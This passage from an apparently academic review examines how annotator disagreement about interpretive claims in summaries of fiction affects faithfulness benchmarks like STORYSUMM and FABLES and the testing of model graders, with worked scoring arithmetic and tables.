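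The merging rule works in one direction. Whenever the annotator and expert protocols disagreed about a summary, the one that had found an error won. This makes sense for oversights, because two groups that miss a wrong number of coins shouldn't outvote one that notices it. It makes less sense for contested claims. Suppose a claim is so evenly balanced that any group has a 50% chance of rejecting it. The chance that at least one group rejects it is 75% with two groups and 87.5% with three. Adding protocols would then make the summaries look worse even if nobody had found a real error. (The researchers' review of the hybrid errors would reduce the last figure somewhat.)

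Some of STORYSUMM's own examples suggest that this happened. In one story, a small stray terrier hears "I'll see you tomorrow" and concludes that Tomorrow is his name. A summary calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow". Only one of the three protocols marked this as an error, because readers can infer that it isn't his name. But the story says the dog knew it was his name, and a summary told from his point of view could reasonably say the same.

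The example that Subbiah and colleagues use to introduce the dataset is also debatable. Its narrator keeps saying that a woman's heart is his, then kills her on Valentine's Day and eats her heart. The summary begins by saying that he "dreams of finding love", which the researchers count as an error that is obvious once pointed out. That opening is certainly misleading, but the narrator himself ends by looking forward to finding "a new love", and the summary goes on to describe both the murder and the cannibalism. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the summary misses the story's double meaning.

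Another summary of this story says he prepares a meal for the woman. That reading is much harder to defend, because he has set out only one plate.

In another case, a summary calls a woman named Hope a victim of a curse that someone had placed on her father. GPT-4 listed this as a possible error because the father was the target, which convinced the hybrid workers. The researchers overruled them because Hope suffers from the curse too. The researchers' reading seems better, but it depends on what "victim" means, and the workers' stricter reading isn't absurd. The claims about Hope and the terrier's name are each true in one sense and false in another, but the merged labels count the first as faithful and the second as an error.

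This case also shows a weakness in the test that compares evidence. The hybrid workers had read an argument and found it persuasive, but the researchers thought it had led them to the wrong answer. Subbiah and colleagues themselves warn that model suggestions heavily influence annotators.

The original 63.5% was still too high, because the workers had missed plain errors. The merged figure of 37.5% is best understood as the share of summaries for which the researchers accepted no objection. Some of the other 62.5% contain clear mistakes, and some probably contain only claims that one careful reader would reject and another would allow. The published counts don't show how many summaries belong to each group. To find out, someone would have to show the errors added by the merging to the annotators who had missed them. An annotator who had overlooked the husband would presumably admit the mistake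 at once, while one who had accepted the terrier's name might not.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

VariErr NLI comes closest to such a follow-up, although it uses pairs of sentences instead of stories. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators review their own explanations and each other's. The annotators didn't talk to each other, so the most confident or talkative person had less chance to win by persistence than in a group discussion.

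Annotators can all approve a label for a doubtful reason, even after reviewing the explanations for it. In one pair, the premise is that "they" made little effort to convert local people to Christianity, "despite the Jesuit presence in Asia". The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose "contradiction". Two explained their choice by saying that the Jesuits had made little effort, and all four later approved both explanations. But "they" probably refers to someone other than the Jesuits, since "despite" would make little sense otherwise. In that case, the premise leaves open whether the Jesuits converted anyone, and "neutral" would have been a better label. The annotators didn't have to consider the argument for "neutral" because none of them had chosen it.

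Chew and colleagues, who reanalysed these judgements, also found that approval depended partly on the pairing of judge and explanation writer, even after accounting for how strict each judge was in general and how difficult the item was. They see this as a sign that some annotators interpret texts in similar ways, but say it doesn't prove that several interpretations are valid, since two people may also share a bad habit. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that people may be more inclined to approve their own explanations, which they judge in four of the 16 pairings among the four annotators.

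In other studies, the researchers themselves judged the reasons. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages describe what Reddit comments implied about people or groups. The researchers analysed the apparent disagreements and concluded that they often reflected defensible alternative interpretations rather than noise.

Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, reached a similar conclusion about very short stories. Three annotators rated 200 retellings in which one event had changed and the ending had to fit it. They agreed poorly on whether a story was logical, with an average correlation of 0.24 between each annotator's ratings and the median of the other two. The researchers then asked for some additional explanations and found that annotators had often formed "differing yet valid interpretations".

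In their example, Evan goes to a shop to buy a bicycle but has forgotten his money, so he looks for something else he can afford. One annotator gave the story the lowest score for logic, because someone without money can't afford anything. Another gave it the highest score, reasoning that Evan had forgotten the large sum for the bicycle but might still have his everyday cash. Both explanations fit the text, and neither annotator seems to have been careless.

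The third annotator also gave the highest score, but said only that forgetting the money and then looking for an alternative was consistent. This explanation doesn't mention how Evan could pay. The annotator may have assumed he had some cash or may not have noticed the problem, and the score is the same either way. *In the Eye of the Beholder* provides some evidence that one label can rest on different reasons. It compared how the same people judged a statement against a text and against an image, in cases where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 of 850 comparisons, the annotator kept the same label but gave a different reason.

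Liu and colleagues collected their extra explanations after the scoring, so some annotators may have come up with a justification for a score they had given without much thought. Weber-Genzel and colleagues showed annotators each other's explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't report doing so. The annotator who found the story illogical might have changed the score after reading the explanation about everyday cash, or might have replied that "his money" means all of it.

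## How disagreement changes faithfulness scores and the testing of model graders

The annotators who disagreed about Evan's story could each defend their score, but a benchmark has to turn such answers into one number. That number depends on decisions that few leaderboard readers look up, such as whether "partial support" counts as a success and whether one rejected sentence fails a whole summary. These decisions also affect tests of model graders, because researchers test a grader by comparing its labels with human ones.

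### Three ways to score the same labels

For FABLES, Kim and colleagues published the share of each label, so anyone can recalculate the ranking:

| Model | Faithful | Partial support | Can't verify | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 4.1% | 11.3% |
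| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 2.7% | 11.5% |

These models wrote their summaries in February 2024 and have long been superseded, so only the arithmetic is still of interest. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate a score from the table. A strict scorer counts only the claims labelled "faithful". A more lenient one also counts "partial support". Someone who distrusts both intermediate labels could calculate the share of faithful claims among only those the reader clearly accepted or rejected.

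| Model | Only "faithful" counts | "Partial support" counts too | Intermediate labels left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 77.6% | 89.7% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 85.9% | 85.7% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scores higher than Mixtral under the strict rule and when the intermediate labels are left out, but Mixtral scores higher when partial support counts. The two models have almost the same share of unfaithful claims, so their ranking depends on how much credit a partly supported claim gets. Mixtral ranks higher if that credit is more than about 0.7 of a point.

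Claude 3 Opus scores highest under all three rules. Its figures cover only 24 of the 26 books, because the model failed to merge its partial summaries of the other two. Even if it had summarized those two books at average length and every claim had been unfaithful, its strict score would still be about 84%.

The reversal is minor. Under the strict rule, the gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5-Turbo amounts to about 20 of Mixtral's 715 claims, and a different choice of books could easily have changed the order. Kim and colleagues describe the two models as on a par. The effect on GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo is arguably more important. They are half a point apart if only "faithful" counts and more than four points apart if partial support counts too, so a developer could see either a tie or a clear winner.

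None of this shows that disagreement about interpretation changed the ranking. A claim can be partly supported even when nobody needs to interpret the book, as when a summary says that a character travels to Paris with two friends but in the book she takes only one. Kim and colleagues consider the intermediate labels more subjective than the others, but they don't report how many of these claims involve motives or themes.

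The recalculation also uses every label as given, although a second reader would have labelled some claims differently. In the two books that a second person labelled, the readers disagreed on about 9% of the claims, which is three times the gap between the scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral. Claude's lead is safer. Even if a second reader downgraded 9% of its claims and none of GPT-4's, Claude would still be ahead by about 82% to 78%.

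### One disputed sentence can fail a summary

When one unsupported sentence fails the whole summary, small disputes add up quickly. Suppose a summary has six sentences, about the average in STORYSUMM, and each has an independent 10% chance of being flagged. The average sentence score is 90%, but the chance that all six sentences pass is 0.9^6, or 53%, so 47% of the summaries fail.

Real objections aren't independent, because a vague summary may attract several and a strict annotator may object to most sentences about feelings. The share of summaries that fail would be 10% if objections always occurred together and 60% if no summary had more than one.

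Taking a majority vote of three annotators on each sentence, as in STORYSUMM's annotator protocol, helps less than one might expect. Suppose one reader in five would reject any given sentence. The chance that two or more of three annotators reject it is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

With six such sentences, 48% of the summaries fail, although four readers in five would accept each sentence.

A rule that fails a summary if any sentence is rejected is especially hard on models that interpret. For example, one model might write six sentences of plot, each with a 2% chance of an error, while another writes the same six and adds two about why the characters acted, each of which annotators reject 20% of the time. On average, 98% of the first model's sentences pass, compared with 93.5% of the second's. But if the objections are independent, the rule fails 11% of the first model's summaries and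 43% of the second's. A developer who trained a model to pass this test would soon teach it to leave out motives.

People who label whole summaries may not apply the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues took four benchmarks, none devoted to fiction, in which each summary has one human label. They had five open-weight models label every sentence, then compared how well the average of the sentence labels and the strict rule each correlated with the human label. The average correlated better for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two, which suggests that people pass many summaries that are mostly right.

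This pattern could also come from mistakes by the models, since a single false alarm fails a summary under the strict rule but only slightly lowers the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore had someone check 492 sentences by hand. They concluded that the models' error rates, which ran from about 10% to 29%, were too low to explain the result. They also looked at summaries that people had passed although all five models found something wrong. They reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and found that 61 were unfaithful.

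The labels don't show whether the annotators overlooked these sentences or noticed and accepted them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that checking every sentence is too demanding, so people go by their overall impression. But leniency is reasonable when a claim is contested. Someone who thinks that "Marta was ashamed" goes slightly too far might still call a summary of her story faithful. A model grader that applied the strict rule perfectly would then disagree with this person and look less accurate than a grader that was as lenient as people are.

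### Contested claims in the answer key

When graders are tested against human labels, contested claims can cause a worse grader to score higher. Suppose one annotator labels 100 claims, of which 80 have a clear answer and 20 would split careful readers evenly. A grader that gets all 80 clear claims right will match the annotator on about half of the contested ones, for a score of about 90%. A second grader misreads four of the clear claims but happens to share the annotator's leanings and matches 16 of the contested labels. It scores 92%, even though it is the only one that made real mistakes.

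Researchers can avoid this by removing contested claims from the test. Kim and colleagues dropped every claim labelled "partial support" or "can't verify" as too subjective, then tested their model graders on the remaining 723 claims from seven books. Readers had called 654 of these faithful and 69 unfaithful. The best grader, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, had an F1 of 58.2 on unfaithful claims. F1 reaches 100 only if a grader finds every unfaithful claim and flags no faithful ones.

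The model's score is poor, and many of its errors had little to do with contested readings. In 13% of them, it confused one character with another. But there is no human score to compare the model's score with. If a second reader disagreed with the first on 5% of the 723 claims, half in each direction, the second reader's F1 would be about 74. The drop is large because the first reader marked only 69 claims as unfaithful, and the second would replace 18 of those with others.

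*LongNovel* (2026), a newer benchmark for detecting hallucinations in summaries of long novels, also leaves out difficult cases. Two researchers in language processing revised and annotated the hallucinations under a criterion that filtered out ambiguous or overly subjective ones. Their kappa was at least 0.82 for every type of error and 1.00 for causal errors. A grader that does well on this benchmark can find clear mistakes in a long story. But the filter removed cases where readers might disagree about why characters act, so the perfect agreement on causal errors doesn't show that readers agree about characters' motives in general.

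### How STORYSUMM's experts pulled ahead

STORYSUMM shows how much a grader's apparent quality can change when only the labels change. Subbiah and colleagues tested automatic methods against the first labels, from the Upwork workers, and against the merged labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries that a grader passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches, so a grader that passes everything gets 50%.

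The best automatic method on the full dataset came from FABLES. ChatGPT split each summary into claims, GPT-4 labelled them, and the summary failed if GPT-4 rejected any claim. On the first labels, the method's balanced accuracy was 67.1%, close to the 68.7% scored by the three researchers who served as experts. On the merged labels, the method's accuracy fell to 65.3%, while the experts' rose to 85.8%.

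Subbiah and colleagues draw the lesson that flawed labels can make a model look as good as an expert. That may be true, but the merged labels include the experts' own. Every summary that the experts rejected counts as unfaithful in the merged set, so they can't have raised a false alarm. Converting the published percentages back into numbers of summaries shows what this did to the scores:

| Grader | Unfaithful summaries caught | Faithful summaries passed | Balanced accuracy |
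|---|---|---|---|
| *First labels* | | | |
| Experts | 24 of 35 | 42 of 61 | 68.7% |
| Best automatic method | 24 of 35 | 40 of 61 | 67.1% |
| *Merged labels* | | | |
| Experts | 43 of 60 | 36 of 36 | 85.8% |
| Upwork workers | 35 of 60 | 36 of 36 | 79.2% |
| Best automatic method | 35 of 60 | 26 of 36 | 65.3% |

Measured against the first labels, the experts and the automatic method caught the same number of unfaithful summaries. The experts also rejected 19 summaries that the Upwork workers had passed, and the automatic method rejected 21. After the merge, all 19 of the experts' extra rejections counted as correct, but only 11 of the automatic method's did, because its rejections were accepted only if one of the human protocols had also found an error in the same summary.

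On the merged labels, the automatic method and the Upwork workers each caught 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The 14-point difference between their scores comes entirely from the automatic method's false alarms. The workers couldn't have any false alarms because the merged labels counted every summary they rejected as unfaithful.

An extreme case shows how strong this advantage is. Suppose someone had tossed a coin to accept or reject each of the 96 summaries, and the researchers had merged those rejections into the labels as well. About 48 summaries would be rejected, including 18 that were faithful under the original merged labels. Those 18 would now count as unfaithful, bringing the total number of unfaithful summaries to 78. Scored against the new labels, the coin tosses would correctly reject 48 of the 78 unfaithful summaries and wrongly reject no faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy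 of about 81%.

The experts did much better than chance, and some of the additional errors they reported are real. The first labels were unfair to them because experts were marked wrong whenever they noticed something the workers had missed. The experts' true lead over the automatic method is therefore probably between the two results, 2 and 20 points. To measure it, a new group of people would have to review every alleged error, including those only the model reported, without knowing who or what had found it.

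Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on the choice of grader. The automatic methods that Subbiah and colleagues tried on the full dataset passed between 18% and 97% of the same summaries. These graders are from 2024 or earlier, and the pass rates of newer ones may well be closer together, but a published faithfulness score means little unless readers know which grader produced it.

### Literal echoes and reasonable inferences

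Those tests mix plain errors with matters of interpretation. Several 2026 studies examined more directly how model graders treat interpretive statements, though none used summaries of fiction.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five models read the transcripts and wrote one sentence on what the speaker was trying to express in each of 712 excerpts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, graded all the sentences. Trained human raters, three per sentence, scored 60 of them on how accurately they captured the speaker's meaning, how much nuance they kept and how clear they were.

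The largest disagreements between the human raters and the model went in both directions:

| What the speaker said | What the interpretation said | Human score | Model's faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished. | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "it gave me a negative, and then some support" | An unreliable system left the speaker frustrated. | 4.22 | 2.00 |
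| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker describes having extensive experience as an educator. | 2.22 | 5.00 |

(The excerpts and interpretations are shortened, and both scores run from 1 to 5.)

The model marked down the interpretation about astonishment for adding information that was "not explicitly stated". That is true, but hardly anyone says "oh my god, that's a lot" without being astonished, or at least pretending to be. Han and colleagues conclude that the model gave higher scores to interpretations that matched the text literally, while the human raters looked for what the speaker meant.

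Some of the gap arises because the model and the human raters were asked different questions. The model judged whether a sentence stayed grounded in the context without adding unsupported information, while the raters judged whether it captured the intended meaning. A person given the model's instructions might also have objected to "astonished". People similarly disagree about how firmly a text must imply a claim before a summary may state it.

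A stricter standard can't explain the last example, however. The speaker didn't say "extensive experience", and the human raters thought the interpretation was weak, yet the model gave it full marks, apparently because it shares a topic with the excerpt. If so, the grader was measuring something closer to resemblance instead of consistently applying a strict definition of faithfulness.

These are extreme cases, which Han and colleagues picked because the scores were so far apart. Individual human raters also agreed only moderately with each other. Across the five models, the overall human and automatic rankings correlated at 0.60, which could easily be chance with so few models. The human raters and the grader ranked the same two models lowest, and Han and colleagues recommend using graders to eliminate weak models rather than to choose the best one. But two random rankings of five models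 would share the same bottom two one time in ten.

A grader that behaved this way with summaries of fiction would tend to reject good claims about motive, such as "Marta was ashamed", and accept ones that tell the reader almost nothing, such as "Marta deals with family letters". Nobody knows how common this is without testing current models on fiction.

### Grading as the poet would

Model graders can also give scores that are too high. In *Poller*, Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026) collected 40 unpublished poems from five Chinese poets and had GPT-4-Turbo explain each poem in terms of eight features, including imagery, rhythm, and thoughts and emotions. The poets then scored the explanations of their own poems from 0 to 100, giving an average of 79. Four model graders scored the same explanations, and their averages ranged from 88 to 93. All four gave higher average scores than the poets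 on all eight features. GPT-4-Turbo, which was grading its own explanations, had the highest average.

Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by having the models play the poet. The prompt included the poet's background and views on poetry, and critics' comments on the poet's other work. In the most successful version, the model also had to state its role before scoring. That version cut GPT-4-Turbo's average error from 14.4 points to 6.1, and the other three models had average errors between 6 and 7 points.

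The method resembles Levinson's proposal that a work means what an informed audience would take its author to have intended, because the grader receives public facts about the poet and judges from those. As when writers graded summaries of their own stories, the poet's view is the only standard for a correct answer.

The measure of error is weak, though, because Wang and colleagues compared the model's average over all 40 poems with the poets' average. A grader that gave every explanation 79 points without reading it would have an average error of about one point, much lower than any of the models' errors. The drop in error with role-playing therefore shows that it made the models less generous overall. The scores would have to be compared poem by poem to show whether it helped the models tell a good reading from a bad one.

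### Consistency is not correctness

When the right answer is in doubt, one way to test a grader is to check whether it agrees with itself or with other graders. These tests can reveal that a grader is unreliable because its answers change at random, but they can't show that consistent answers are correct. Two models could be perfectly consistent even if one always said the top falls at the end of *Inception* and the other always said it keeps spinning.

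Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, report more than 94% agreement on a highly interpretive task, scoring the literary quality of short stories rather than the faithfulness of summaries. Their system uses 12 criteria, such as emotional complexity and moral reflection. They applied it to 50 literary classics, 30 pulp magazine stories and 20 stories written by language models. One grader scored each story in five rounds, and a second checked the result.

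Both graders were the same model, GPT-5-mini. According to the main text, the second grader was independent and could not see the first grader's output, but according to the appendix, it received all five rounds of that output. Two scores counted as agreeing if they differed by less than half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. This margin is generous, since the classics and the pulp stories differed by only 0.17 points on average. The graders could therefore have agreed on every story and still disagreed about which group was better.

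Wang and Zhou also had the model score stories from only their titles and authors. The average score was 3.72, compared with 3.74 when it received only the text. They see this mostly as an advantage, because it suggests that the system works with or without an established critical reputation, though they admit that the model may recognise famous stories. But the model may also give scores without any real basis, since it scored the 20 stories by language models without seeing their text, and critics have presumably written nothing about them. Similar averages may also hide large differences between the two scores for the same story.

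Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the 94% is agreement between two model graders and that human experts still need to check the scores. They nevertheless conclude that the system's reliability is comparable to that of expert literary criticism, which they didn't measure.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two models wrote from the full text of well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. A model grader usually preferred those based on the text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other classics it often preferred the ones from memory. These may repeat what critics have said about the books, and a grader trained on the same criticism may score them higher for that reason. The study didn't test this explanation, but it is a good reason to test faithfulness on books that the models haven't seen.

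Comparing different models with each other and with experts is more informative. In *Selective Reception*, Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues (2026) studied how later writers explained the commentary of Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century rabbi who hinted at mystical teachings without spelling them out. They used language models to extract relations between ideas from these texts, for example that one writer identifies a divine attribute with a particular divine power. Each relation is a claim about what a text says, so checking it is much like checking a claim in a summary.

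Two scholars of the tradition judged whether 147 of these relations were correct, and their kappa was only 0.18. Miller and colleagues consider this disagreement reasonable, because whether a writer "identifies" two things or merely "associates" them is a matter of interpretation.

Miller and colleagues then tested the model graders on 60 relations where the two scholars agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.35 with the scholars, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.04, hardly better than chance. On another set of 473 relations, the two models had a kappa of 0.36 with each other. Gemini therefore seems to have agreed more with Claude than with the scholars, although the sets differ and the first is small. If they had relied only on agreement between models, Miller and colleagues would have had little reason to doubt Gemini.

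Even that comparison depends on the correction for chance agreement. The two models gave the same verdict on about 90% of the relations, and a version of the statistic that sets chance agreement at 50% gives 0.81 for the same labels.

The most interpretive relations caused the most difficulty. The scholars found fault with 44% of the relations in which one thing symbolises another, but with only 12% of those in which two things are associated. When only one of the two model graders objected to a relation, they usually disagreed about its name. Only 12% of these cases involved a relation that the text didn't contain. Running the extraction again produced identical results, including any mistakes.

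Miller and colleagues used Gemini for all their reported scores, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 for the four models that extracted relations. Because Gemini's judgments matched the scholars' poorly, they use these scores to compare the models, not to measure accuracy. That is sensible, but as they point out, the comparison will also be wrong if Gemini rejects one model's way of naming relations more often than another's.

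Agreement among many models can hide a defensible reading. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared the marks that three trained examiners and 26 model graders gave to the same 15 answers to essay questions from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules settled how to grade, all 29 agreed closely. Where the rules left room for interpretation, the examiners split two to one between readings that the study considers equally coherent. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the two examiners in the majority. None of the models, including the larger, more expensive and more capable ones, reproduced the third examiner's reading.

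The vote against the third examiner is weaker evidence of a mistake than it appears. The models come from similar data and training, so their agreement isn't 22 separate pieces of evidence, and with only three examiners, replacing one could have changed which reading was in the majority. If a benchmark's model grader is chosen for its agreement with this panel, it will share the majority's reading and apply it to every answer it marks.

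## Protocols that aim at one answer

Designers of a benchmark that applies one reading to every answer can choose that reading on purpose. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation. Researchers write one standard into the guidelines and train annotators to apply it, whatever the annotators think. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask for each annotator's own judgement and record how the answers vary. The better approach depends on the purpose. A social media company needs labels that follow its content policy, while someone studying what people find hateful needs to know where they differ. Röttger and colleagues object mainly to datasets whose creators never chose between the two approaches, because the labels then neither follow one standard nor show the range of opinion.

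Most faithfulness benchmarks need one label per claim, so they are prescriptive at least in intent. Their designers can get that label in several ways, which differ in how they handle disagreement between annotators. Suppose one annotator accepts the claim "Marta was ashamed" and another rejects it. A protocol resolves the disagreement if it gives one of them a good reason to change the label. It avoids the disagreement if nobody has to judge the claim any more. It hides the disagreement if the two still disagree but the labels or scores no longer show it.

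### Writing the standard down

Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines can do. They divided 60 annotators at random into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
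| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition agreed no more often than people who gave their personal feelings, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided the two groups. This is a concern for any one-sentence standard of support, such as SQuALITY's. The comparison isn't exact, though, because many claims in a summary are plain facts that people can check without much guidance.

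Detailed guidelines for motive claims might require annotators to accept a motive only if the narrator or the character states it. Everyone would then reject "Marta was ashamed". This rule resolves the disagreement if the annotators differed only on how strongly a text must imply a claim. But if one thinks she was ashamed and the other thinks she hated the letters, the rule hides their disagreement, because they now give the same label while still interpreting Marta differently. A rule to accept any plausible motive would produce the same agreement on the opposite label. The kappa of 0.78 is therefore evidence that people can follow a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is good.

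Written guidelines have the advantage that other people can read them and object. A closed list of motives also imposes a standard, but less openly.

Guidelines also make disagreement easier to act on. In prescriptive annotation, disagreement means either that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Researchers can fix both, though they can't close every gap. Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and Facebook's guidelines for its moderators were 300 pages long in 2021. A novelist can imply a motive in more ways than anyone could list, so annotators will sometimes have to use their own judgement.

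### Smaller units

A simpler way to increase agreement is to ask about less text at a time. Krishna and colleagues found that graders judged each summary as a whole in 37 of 44 papers in which people had evaluated long summaries. They compared two sets of scores for the same summaries of science fiction stories. For an earlier study, three annotators had rated each summary from 1 to 100. Krishna and colleagues instead had three annotators mark every clause as faithful or not, and used the share of faithful clauses as the score. The average standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 points to 6.8. On summaries of biomedical articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3.

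Different people gave the two kinds of score, and those who judged clauses had first passed a test with planted errors, so they may have been more consistent annotators. But there is also a good reason to expect the drop. Someone who rates a whole summary has to decide how many errors it contains and how much each one matters. One annotator might take off 5 points for a wrong motive and another 40. Annotators who judge clauses don't have to agree on how much an error matters, because the method assumes that every clause counts equally. Krishna and colleagues say that unequal weights might be better, but that what matters most differs between fields and between readers.

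Averaging can also hide disagreements about the clauses themselves. Suppose two annotators judge a summary with 20 clauses:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 14 | 2 |
| A rejects | 2 | 2 |

A and B each reject four clauses, so both give the summary 80%, and the spread between their scores is zero. But they agree on only two of the six clauses that either rejects, and their kappa is 0.38. Their scores would be identical even if the other two clauses A rejects were about feelings and the other two B rejects were about events.

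Krishna and colleagues also report agreement on single clauses, which doesn't have this problem. All three annotators agreed on 82% of the clauses about stories (kappa 0.74) and on 74% of those about biomedical articles (kappa 0.53). The difference is larger than the spreads of 6.8 and 7.3 points suggest. Many of the story summaries came from models that were already weak by the standards of 2023, and their errors may have been easy to spot, which might explain why people agreed more about fiction.

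The remedy is to publish the clause labels, as Krishna and colleagues did. The labels are less useful under a shorter version of their method, in which each annotator judges a different random half of the clauses. This version ranked the summaries much as before (the rank correlation with full annotation was 0.78 to 0.89), although the spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%. But two annotators would have only about a quarter of the clauses in common, so the labels would not show where they disagreed about the rest.

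### Reasons and quotations

Researchers can also require annotators to justify their labels. This prevents some disagreements, since an annotator who looks for a supporting passage may find that the claim is wrong. It also leaves a record that others can examine. The FABLES data from Kim and colleagues includes quotations for 3,051 of the 3,158 claims, but written reasons for only 1,513.

The quotations often covered only part of the argument. Kim and colleagues examined the rejected claims and found that readers had provided evidence for every part of their reasoning 51.6% of the time (a table in the same paper gives 56.1%). Where evidence was missing, it was usually because the reader could find nothing in the book for or against the claim. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a reader who says that Juniper never admires Athena has no passage to quote.

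Even a relevant quotation may not convince someone who hasn't read the book. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to label claims using only the passages that readers had quoted. When it had the whole book instead, its F1 rose from 25.9 to 38.6 on unfaithful claims and from 67.5 to 93.2 on faithful ones. One reason is that a quoted line may use "she" where the claim gives a name, so the passage makes sense only to someone who knows the scene.

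Claims about events suffer least from these problems, because an event usually happens in one place in the text. One summary said that Alex attended a gathering at Victor's house, but a single line in the book shows that it was at Helen's. Among the claims that readers rejected, one step of reasoning was enough for 46.5% of those about events, 30.6% of those about causes and motives, and 16.7% of those about the narrative as a whole. (The last two figures rest on 36 claims each.) To show that a novel is about memory, a reader has to collect passages from different chapters and argue that they belong together. Someone who thinks the novel is about money can do the same with other passages.

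A strict rule about evidence would therefore cause some claims about themes to be mislabeled. Annotators who must quote a passage to accept a claim will have to reject some true ones, and annotators who must quote a passage to reject a claim will let false ones through, because no single passage shows that a theme is absent. Under either rule, the label depends partly on how easy it is to find a quotation, and the data don't record disagreement about the theme itself. Kim and colleagues avoided this by asking for quotations only where they were relevant. STORYSUMM's annotators had to give a reason only when they rejected a sentence, so accepting a doubtful sentence was less work than rejecting it.

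Annotators who disagree about a motive may both quote the same line, such as the one about the letters under the cushion. In that case, requiring a quotation shows only that both have read the passage.

It might seem that annotators would agree more if they all received the relevant passages in advance. Krishna and colleagues tried this with 50 clauses that contained a planted error and 50 that didn't:

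| Highlighted passages | Correct labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 |
| Chosen by an algorithm | 92% | 0.64 |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 |

The planted errors were swapped names and added or removed negations, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with motives. The annotators' comments suggest that highlighting would help even less with motives. Most said they had to read the whole story first, and one found keyword searches less helpful for "words that had synonyms or emotions".

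### What extraction leaves out

An annotator can judge only the claims on the list. If a summary says that Marta may have been ashamed and the extracted claim is "Marta was ashamed", a cautious statement that nearly everyone would accept becomes one that readers disagree about, and the summary loses a point for a claim it didn't make.

FABLES contains a similar case. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* gives two reasons for Iris's ambition as a journalist: she loves her dead brother, and she wants to know why he went to war. In the claims that GPT-4 extracted from this summary, her ambition is driven by a desire to uncover the truth about the war, and her love for her brother is missing. The reader therefore judged a motive that the summary hadn't quite given, and couldn't judge the omitted one. Such cases may be rare, since Kim and colleagues traced all 100 claims in a random sample to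 the summaries. In a separate check for omissions, they found that a sentence about a woman on trial for witchcraft had lost the words "misunderstood by her village". They call this a minor detail, but it helps explain why anyone accused her.

Extraction can also remove the context that makes a claim true. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in health care and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was right. Novels contain many such cases because characters change. "Elizabeth dislikes Darcy" is true in the early chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* and false at the end.

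Keeping all the context in the claim also has a drawback, because one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) propose a compromise in *TriQua*. They split "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into a core statement about the population and two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. A model grader sees all three together but can mark each as right or wrong, so a wrong year loses one point out of three. A qualifier can also state a cause. "Marta hid the letters because she was ashamed" would become a statement that she hid them, with shame attached as the reason, and a grader who doubted the shame could still accept the rest. This identifies the point in dispute but doesn't settle it. Liu and colleagues tested the method on biographies, where its scores correlated at about 0.9 with human ones.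 They designed it to extract only objective facts, so it might leave out the shame altogether.

Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, leaves out such material on purpose. A language model processes an answer sentence by sentence in three stages:

1. **Selection.** The model removes whatever nobody could verify. From a sentence saying that Islamic calligraphy developed various styles, "reflecting the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization", it keeps only the part about the styles. It drops a sentence about what regenerative medicine "could" do entirely, because a possibility isn't a specific fact.
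2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words with an unclear reference and for sentences whose grammar allows two meanings. It resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the right meaning in context. Otherwise it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and discards all of it, including any parts that are clear.
3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into claims and puts information that it has inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

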